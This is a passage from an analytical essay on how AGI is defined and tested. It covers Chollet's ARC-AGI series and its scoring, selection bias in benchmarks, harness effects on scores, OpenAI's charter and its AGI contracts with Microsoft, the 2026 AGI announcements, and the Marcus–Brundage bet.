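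Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well at everything computable. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single algorithm works best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had already answered that this theorem gives all problems equal weight, whereas their definition does not. Leike and Hutter later proved that an ordinary, finite program can come as close as anyone likes to AIXI's score by storing a table of what AIXI would do over a long enough initial period, though the table might be far too big to build.

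Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do useful things that they can't. Unlike a fixed list of tasks, this definition emphasizes how quickly a system learns. But a tester would still have to decide which tasks are important.

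## ARC-AGI and tests built from what machines fail

Goldfeder and colleagues wanted to judge a system by how quickly it learns. François Chollet had proposed a definition of intelligence based on this idea in 2019, with a set of puzzles to test it. The puzzles grew into a series called ARC-AGI, whose designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on the third version, and by November several had scored above 97%. That rise counts against the view that the series was circular, since a test built from what machines fail should then guarantee that they fail it.

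### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what a system already knew and how much experience it had. Leaving out some weights, his formula gives a system credit for each task as follows:

credit = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution that the system started with. Experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that the system could not have taken from its training. A system's intelligence is its average credit over a chosen range of tasks. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures these quantities by program length, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

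Suppose two programs, each with priors of 0.2, master a puzzle with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One needs 0.3 units of experience and the other needs 4.8. The first gets a credit of 0.5/0.5, or 1, and the second gets 0.5/5, or 0.1, although an ordinary exam would give them the same mark.

The first ARC-AGI puzzles use coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver usually sees three pairs of "before" and "after" grids, works out the rule that connects each pair, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles assume only knowledge that children typically have by the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. In a 2020 competition, the best program scored about 20%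 by searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

Scores rose quickly once OpenAI and others built models that reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format, but its puzzles take a person about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. Chollet and Mike Knoop set up a foundation, ARC Prize, to run the tests. By November 2026, its *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

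Chollet and Knoop suspect that preparation explains some of this progress. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on one puzzle, it referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the numbers ARC-AGI uses, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The model had evidently learned from ARC material, though this doesn't show that it had seen the secret puzzles. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions. In Chollet's formula, this practice would count as experience and reduce the model's credit. The published score leaves it out, so the test measures only part of what the definition describes.

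### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to step on a symbol that changes the shape of a key, then carry the key to a matching lock before running out of moves. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a lesson.

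The foundation's paper on the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores each completed level by comparing the AI's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. The second case is mostly theoretical, because the launch rules stopped an AI after about five times as many actions as a person needs. Only moves in the game count as actions, and the AI can think for any length of time between them. Later levels carry more weight, so a model that plays the first level of a five-level game perfectly and then gets stuck scores 1/15, or about 7%, for that game.

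At launch, the baseline was the second-best performance among about ten people who had tried the game. On 14 April it became the median performance on each level, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, a player's early choice could rule out the shortest route, so the second-best player might just have been lucky. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, which lets high efficiency on one level make up for slight inefficiency on another. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and AI.

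The new baseline is harder to meet than "median person" suggests, because it includes only the people who completed the level. In one public game, 2 of 14 players finished, so the baseline for its last level comes from those two.

*momom2's Shortform*, on LessWrong, calls the contrast between human and AI scores "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers adjusted the method until it gave the result they wanted. Squaring does penalize any AI that is less efficient than a person, which is one of the complaints, but it didn't create the gap. If the launch rules stopped an AI at five times the baseline, its efficiency on any level it completed was at least 1/5, so squaring made the score for that level at most five times smaller. The best score at launch, 0.37%, would then have been no more than about 2% without squaring.

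### What a human score of 100% means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human score is 100% because the foundation tried out 414 candidate games on members of the public and admitted only those that at least two people finished. The score therefore doesn't show that a typical person beats every game.

The foundation has published the results for its 25 public games, which it made easier than the private ones. People finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42%. Someone who completes half the levels of a game would get partial credit under the AI scoring rule, and momom2 estimates from the published graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. The previous version had the same problem. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, points out that the human score of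 100% on that version meant that at least two people had solved at least part of each task. Its writer knew of no individual who had scored 100% on the tasks used to rank AI systems.

Under the same rule, AI would get credit for any game that two out of ten models could finish. This would hardly have raised AI's score in March 2026, because no leading model scored even half a percent. The foundation's slogan exaggerated the gap between humans and AI, but comparing one model with one ordinary person would still have shown a very large gap.

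### Keeping the tasks that machines fail

In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Chollet and Knoop describe the ARC-AGI series as an attempt to drive that gap towards zero by writing a new test whenever AI catches up with the old one. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". The announcement of the human study presented its dataset as evidence that "we do not yet have AGI".

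A sceptic could abuse this method by collecting tasks that machines fail and concluding from those failures that machines lack general intelligence. If the machines improve, the sceptic can collect new tasks. Bubeck's search for impressive answers from GPT-4 had the same fault, except that it selected for successes.

Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and a tester keeps only the 200 it failed. If the model makes the same mistakes again, it scores 0% on the new test. A second model also solves 80% of the original tasks, but its errors are independent of the first model's, so it should solve about 160 of the 200, or 80%. The models did equally well on the original tasks, so the gap between them comes entirely from choosing tasks that the first model failed.

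The same arithmetic applies if the second test-taker is a person. A tester who keeps only the 160 tasks that the person solved and the model failed will report a score of 100% for people and 0% for AI. Keeping only the 160 or so tasks that the model solved and the person failed would reverse the scores.

Real errors are rarely independent, because some tasks are hard for every model. If the second model failed 120 of the 200 selected tasks and 80 of the other 800, it would still score 80% on the original set but only 40% on the selected one. Selection therefore lowers the score of the model used for filtering the most, and lowers other models' scores to the extent that they share its weaknesses.

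Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, used leading AI models to filter its questions. Experts in many fields submitted difficult questions, and the organisers tested each one on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. A question that called for an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, and expert review reduced them to 2,500 for the final exam.

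GPT-4o and o1 scored below 10% at release, which the filter had made almost certain. They scored above zero partly because a model can answer the same question differently on another try. DeepSeek-R1's result is more informative because it played no part in the filtering. It also scored below 10% on the text-only questions, so the exam must have been hard for models of that period in general. By November 2025, Google was reporting 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without search or other tools. But even the early scores were weak evidence about general intelligence, because most people would also score close to zero on specialist questions from dozens of fields.

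ARC-AGI-3 used a milder kind of selection. The foundation says it removed games that people found too hard, and levels that random button-pressing could solve more than once in 10,000 tries. It doesn't mention removing any game because a leading model had beaten it. The designers did choose a format they expected AI to find difficult, but that couldn't ensure later models would fail.

### From under 1% to a perfect score

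In spring 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 playing the games. Its analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, reports that the models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus learned that one key rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes beat a level by luck and carried a wrong theory into the next.

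Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.1% |
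| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100.0% |

Astra has two scores because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its task and keeps its notes. The foundation's results page lists the higher score, 99.9%, so the November scores are probably comparable with that one rather than with 62.7%.

Squaring the ratio of human actions to AI actions may have made the rise in scores look more sudden than it was, much as all-or-nothing marking did for "emergent" abilities. An AI that finishes every level scores about 6% if it takes four times as many actions as humans, 25% if it takes twice as many, and 100% if it takes the same number. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% could mean that it finished every game using far more actions than humans, or that it finished a few games efficiently and failed the rest.

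Not every model improved. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a similar ARC-AGI-2 score, 83.9%, but scored 72.4% on the games. The harness may explain some of that difference, but the scores suggest that models can become good at the grid puzzles without being able to explore an unfamiliar game, and that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is not a reliable sign of general learning ability.

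ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who had completed the level, and that on average it used about half as many. Astra kept track of each game in a shorthand it had made up, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for moving part of a mechanism.

Once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, the designers had predicted that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, because even an AI that beat a game would need much more exploration than a person. ARC Prize reports that this is still true of programs that search by brute force.

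The failed prediction is good evidence that the test was not circular, because its designers chose a measure on which they thought AI would lose, and it won. To their credit, they reported the mistake themselves.

Chollet's definition measures efficiency by experience and doesn't count computing costs. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 per game, while people received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. That difference doesn't undermine the score, but Astra's prior experience matters, and outsiders don't know how many similar games OpenAI used in training. The private games differ by design from the public ones, which makes narrow preparation harder, but a developer could still have trained a model on thousands of games with the same kind of grid and controls.

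### Two harnesses and two scores

The foundation originally wanted no harness in its official results, except for a short prompt telling the model that it was playing a game and should win. It had good evidence for this rule. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 that raised the model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had developed the harness using a few public games, so some of the skill in the first result was theirs.

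Astra's two harnesses contained no such advice about the games. In what the foundation calls the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to keep as the game goes on, and loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own software features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. People in the human study could remember what they had been thinking, so in that respect the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions.

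TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning was set to "none". This was higher than its best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW also notes that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. OpenAI relied on the 99.9% figure when it announced that the AGI era had begun.

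The headline goes too far, however. Noqta, a company blog, reports that OpenAI had disputed Sol's 7.8%, and gives 38.3% as the rival figure. Taking that figure at face value gives a rough comparison:

| Model | Standard harness | Alternative setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the setup adds 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Changing the model adds 55 points in the first column and 62 in the second. These differences are approximate because the two alternative setups may not have been identical, but the model seems to have mattered more than the setup.

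Bennett's point about software and hardware implies that a score belongs to the model and harness together, so "Astra scored 99.9%" is incomplete without a description of the harness. In a third setup, Astra could also write and run programs. It wrote a maze solver for one game and later added rules for combat and moving guards. The foundation says that those results describe the model and its tools together, and that the people it tested had no such tools.

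What counts as part of a model, rather than its harness, also changes. momom2 compares the original ban on harnesses to forbidding a model to reason step by step. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers wrapped around a model, before OpenAI built it into o1. The foundation always allowed a company to do as it liked on its own servers, so a method banned as assistance one month could count as part of the model the next. After Astra, the foundation sensibly decided to publish both scores with labels.

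### Seeing the game or planning the moves

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 might also mean that a model couldn't see the game properly. Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that perception, not planning, determines the results. A model may receive each picture as a table of 4,096 numbers, one for each cell. Most people would struggle to find their way through a maze in that form, even though the table contains the same information as the picture.

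To test this, Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several formats. With the table of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions. When it also had a description of the layout and could run programs, it needed 6. The human baseline was about 10. This was a single trial on one easy level, so it shows that the format can matter a great deal but not how often it does.

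Banwait also built a system called Sarbloh, which describes the objects on the screen to a freely available model before the model chooses its moves. Its results give limited support to the thesis. Across the 25 public games, Sarbloh scored 59.4% without the descriptions and 63.5% with them, though other settings may also have differed. In the official competition on private games, improvements to its memory and other software raised its score from 0.27 to 10.98 points before Banwait added the full perception system. Its score rose to 16.53 after he added that system and made further changes.

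By Banwait's count, 72% of the points that Sarbloh lost without the descriptions came from levels it never finished. He blames these failures on "perceptual misinduction", by which he means a wrong belief about what an object is or does. But finding out what an unfamiliar object does is the reasoning that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test, so calling every such mistake perceptual partly decides by definition whether the failures come from perception or reasoning.

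The foundation argues that perception is not the limiting factor, citing Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% on one game with the Duke harness. That score shows only that the model could see that particular game with help. The spring recordings are better evidence, since the models often noticed what had changed on the screen but misunderstood why.

Banwait's argument matters more for low scores than for high ones. A model may fail because it processes the images poorly, so the March results may have understated how well models could reason. But a model that beats nearly every game in fewer moves than people must be able to interpret the images and plan.

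### What a perfect score would prove

After Astra's result, ARC Prize wrote that it had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. These points were already true in March, so the foundation did not invent a new objection when AI began to win.

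The foundation had been much more confident about what failure meant. Push to Talk, a newsletter about video games, quotes the view that while the benchmark remains unsolved, "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI". A fair test can provide stronger evidence when a system fails than when it passes. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being general, and that general systems pass 95% of the time and others 50%. A failure lowers the chance to about 1%, while a pass raises it only to about 17%. But if failing is evidence against AGI, passing must be at least weak evidence for it. The foundation accepts this when it calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization".

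A score below 1% was evidence against general intelligence, but treating it as proof was still overconfident. That assumes a generally intelligent system would nearly always pass, but people failed to finish most of their attempts at the public games, and Astra lost 37 points when its harness changed.

Refusing to treat a perfect score on one test as proof of AGI is honest and modest, but Chollet's wider criterion is more troublesome. He says AGI will be here when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. No single test can establish that, because someone might always think of another task. The criterion could gain support if many people searched hard for such tasks and found none, but to settle anything, somebody would have to specify beforehand who should search, for how long, and how much an obscure exception would matter.

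Chollet's criterion also asks for more than general intelligence. Just as people fall for optical illusions, an AI might keep a few odd weaknesses forever and still be as broadly capable as a person. Meeting the criterion would be very strong evidence that a system is AGI, but failing it because of a handful of strange tasks would be weak evidence that it isn't.

The foundation is considering making its next tests measure whether AI can improve itself and produce open-ended innovations. Those abilities may be worth measuring, but they aren't easy for ordinary people. Most people would probably fail such a test too, so an AI system's failure would no longer show the gap between people and AI that the series set out to measure.

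## Contracts, wagers and company announcements of AGI

The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 would not call GPT-6 Astra AGI, but Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did so in September 2026. OpenAI had published a definition of AGI in 2018, before it had any system that could plausibly be called AGI. It had also signed contracts under which Microsoft would lose valuable rights once AGI arrived. But Brockman did not use the definition in his announcement, and by then the companies had rewritten the contracts.

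### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave almost the same definition in *The OpenAI Mission*, a blog post about the company's new legal structure.

This definition doesn't depend on any benchmark, so a developer can't meet it by training a model on published questions. It even gives some weight to the work in Marsh's kitchen, because people pay cooks. But somebody still has to decide which work is economically valuable. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, makes this objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), saying the answer depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward.

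It may also depend on the machines. Suppose that all the work in an economy is worth $100 and that machines outperform people at $60 worth of it, so they meet the definition. Competition then lowers the price of the machines' work to $10, while the remaining work still sells for $40. The machines now outperform people at only a fifth of the work by value, so they no longer meet the definition, even though they haven't become any less capable. Larry Tesler's definition of intelligence similarly excluded whatever machines had already done. The charter could avoid this problem by fixing the list of jobs and their prices at a particular date, but it doesn't.

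The charter also promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. It is hard to say when OpenAI would have to keep this promise, because there is no agreed way to tell whether someone has built AGI.

### The agreements with Microsoft

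Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a term that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived. The 2019 contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (Techyes, 2026), the contract copied the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter almost word for word.

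A 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold to the definition of AGI. Willison quotes a report in The Information, based on documents OpenAI gave to investors, that AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as adding to the requirement about work, not replacing it. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

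On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end with that confirmation or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would choose the experts or what definition they would apply. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed.

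Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI trigger. The amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft, in its version of the announcement, calls these payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause has ended, and says The Verge reached the same conclusion.

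Fixed dates are easier to enforce than a disputed concept. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the problem to catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a disaster. Issuers of these bonds have moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of experimental drugs similarly agree to pay more if the US regulator approves the treatment by a certain date.

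### Profit as a measure of intelligence

The $100 billion threshold was an attempt at a trigger of this kind. Accountants already know how to measure profit, and OpenAI couldn't meet the threshold by choosing convenient exam questions. The company was also losing money, so success wasn't guaranteed.

Profit is a poor measure of intelligence because it also depends on other things, such as costs and competition. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year from a model that costs $40 billion a year to run. It will take ten years to make $100 billion in profit. If cheaper chips cut the running cost to $25 billion, it will take four years with the same model. A brilliant model might never make a profit if a rival gave away an equally good one. Apple has made far more than $100 billion from phones and computers that do not have general intelligence. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms for psychological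 tests, the profit figure has very little construct validity.

The reported wording was also less objective than it sounds, because it required systems with the *ability* to generate the profits. A company might claim that ability years before it earned the money, and somebody would then have to judge a forecast instead of checking the accounts.

Still, a commercial contract doesn't have to measure intelligence. The profit condition would have worked well enough if its only purpose was to determine when the investors had earned their agreed return, but it would be a mistake to treat that date as the day a machine became generally intelligent.

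### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman told journalists that people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he left it "up to the reader to decide", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

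He was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the release. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next model might cross most people's threshold for AGI. This claim is hard to refute because it covers three models, one of which doesn't exist yet. Testing whether Astra had crossed most people's threshold would require people to have written down their thresholds beforehand.

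Under the October 2025 agreement, the expert panel would have reviewed a declaration of AGI, and OpenAI could have gained a lot of money from a favourable verdict. By September 2026 neither was true. That removes one reason to suspect Brockman's motives, though he was still selling a product. It also meant he could announce AGI without anyone being responsible for checking the claim.

Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September, crediting Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised 400,000 more of the chips used to train and run AI in the same post. That day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Fortune (2026) reports that one supporter called Huang the "most credible referee", an odd description given that his company sells the chips. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang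 had a financial incentive. He did, but he could still be right. Marcus's stronger objection, reported in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, is that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions".

Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, in answer to the podcaster Lex Fridman, whose criterion involved an AI building a billion-dollar company (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). If AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived with a model released in September. Huang may have switched to a stricter standard in between, but if so, he didn't say what it was.

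Critics of the announcements used flawed standards of their own. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right that such things exist, but a system can make a few childish mistakes and still have general intelligence. Walsh was judging Astra by whether it matched *all* human cognitive abilities, which is a much higher standard.

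Johnson told the same magazine that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject the announcements as unproven, but it doesn't show that Astra falls short, since a sceptic needs a definition as much as Brockman does. Altman himself had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### The AGI Society's comparison

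A week after the release, the AGI Society, a group of researchers with its own conference and journal, compared Astra with tests proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and added that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

The proposals it lists differ widely. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from the machine's design. The Coffee Test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's house. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test asks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 bears on one of the more recent proposals, but nobody has run Astra on many of the others, and a missing result is neither a pass nor a failure. Anyone who picks tests from such a long list after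 seeing Astra's scores can make Astra look general or narrow, as Hill and Marsh did with exams and cooking.

The Society also warns against crediting one system with what several have done. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the AGI announcements. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it, but many readers could easily have assumed that Astra had found it. A company whose separate programs cover many abilities doesn't necessarily own a generally intelligent system.

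The comparison partly shares this problem. Its entry for Astra on both the Turing test and the Lovelace Test is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models. The Society labels this clearly, and it is a reasonable guess because a new model can usually do what its predecessors did. But the results don't come from testing Astra, and GPT-4.5's success in San Diego depended heavily on its persona prompt.

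### The Marcus–Brundage wager

The most specific test on the Society's list is a bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

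Two people with opposite expectations wrote these terms before either knew the result, so each had a reason to object to wording that favoured the other. A panel accepted by both men will judge the result. The panel can allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so that an AI doesn't fail merely because no company tried the task. The AI can be tailored to the tasks to some extent, but using ten completely separate systems isn't allowed.

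Marcus and Brundage took the tasks for their bet from Marcus's earlier lists and left out anything physical, including cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. They didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Marsh's test was therefore once a candidate, and they dropped it for practical reasons unrelated to what intelligence is.

Nobody appears to have published a task-by-task ruling. The table below gives a provisional one, based on mathematical results from autumn 2026 and the scores in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

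| Task | Relevant evidence | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers | No direct test | Unclear |
| Answer questions about the plot and characters of a new novel | Astra scored 100% at finding passages in texts longer than most novels | Probably met |
| Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, without obvious inventions | Astra scored 4.2% on an internal test for made-up claims, against 12.2% for its predecessor (lower is better) | Unclear |
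| Learn the basics of almost any new video game and solve its puzzles | Near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score | Met for small puzzle games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Praise from a legal software company | Unclear |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Astra scored 53.3% on the main FrontierCode test | Not met as worded |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | None | Not shown |
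| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | None | Not shown |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis | Met if mathematics counts |
| Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Astra's work on Navier–Stokes and Claude's proof in Lean | Probably met |

Four tasks look met or nearly met on a generous reading, and three are unclear. Even if the judges accepted all seven, Brundage would still need one of the code, book or screenplay tasks to win.

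The result may therefore depend on how a few words are read. If "bug-free" is taken literally, most professional programmers would fail the coding task, because no large program is certain to be free of bugs. If it means that an experienced tester finds no serious fault, an AI might pass soon or might have passed already. The legal task has a similar problem. If a model invents one in every hundred cases it cites, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one fake. The model can write a clean brief most of the time but not reliably every time, and the terms don't specify which standard applies.

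The discovery task requires "little or no human involvement", so a strict judge might exclude the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Levent Alpöge guided Claude towards it. The judge might also object that mathematics isn't science, or that settling an old conjecture doesn't shift a paradigm. The proof is surely at least as difficult as much of the work that wins Nobel prizes, so it would be perverse to reject it because mathematics has no Nobel. The objection about guidance is more serious, and the judges would have to consider how much of the work was Alpöge's.

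Marcus and Brundage tightened some of the wording. They added the comparison with the *New York Times* as a clarification. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to proofs that rely on material already in formal libraries, or within a few more pages of reading. An AI now has to convert 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. The standard is clear, but converting one long proof of a famous theorem wouldn't meet it. Someone would have to choose the 20 papers and run the test.

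Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, pointing out that he helped to write *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. That charge is unfair, because the bet is ten months older than the definition. Still, a critic with two definitions can always cite the one that a new model fails, and Forrester is right that the tasks are hard. Most people could follow a film and a novel and learn a video game, but very few could also write a prizewinning book and make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so nearly everyone would fall well short of eight. Success would be strong evidence of generality, as the bettors say, but a score of five or six would be weak evidence against it.

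### Forecasts with stated criteria

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. They therefore mostly doubted that AI would manage eight of Marcus's proposed achievements in three years, but they thought it 96% likely to manage more than two before 2030.

Those odds are nearly two years old and predate every model in the table, so they are no guide to Brundage's chances today. The site's forecasters also badly underestimated AI on the Riemann hypothesis. But nothing in the table shows that AI has reached the standard for books or screenplays, and Marcus is still more likely to win if the judges read the terms strictly. The question can be settled only when the bet is, and every ambiguity in the judges' instructions applies to it too.

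Even an imperfect criterion makes a forecast easier to judge. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews forecasts for that year. It rated Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities made the prediction difficult to evaluate. It rated a prediction by the programmer Victor Taelin false without qualification. Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and had defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could.

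Taelin's criterion was easy to check because it left out most of what people mean by "general". A program that proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean would presumably meet it, but so might a program that could only prove theorems.

### Who writes and certifies a definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, presents DAF-AGI, a procedure for auditing definitions of AGI. It scores each definition on five criteria for how well the definition could settle a public dispute. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who may revise it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, and whether outsiders can verify it. DAF-AGI is meant for governments and others who have to decide whether to adopt someone else's definition. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition from a company with a stake in the verdict isn't necessarily wrong,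 but that its origin matters when people want to use it as a public standard, just as it would for a safety rule written by the firm it regulates.

Aguilera Briones tried the framework on the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under only one of five families of definitions:

| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
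|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Passes |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of breadth and depth, such as Google DeepMind's | Does not pass |
| Profile on human ability tests | Does not pass |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Does not pass |

A sixth position holds that AGI is too ill-defined for a yes or no, and so gives no verdict.

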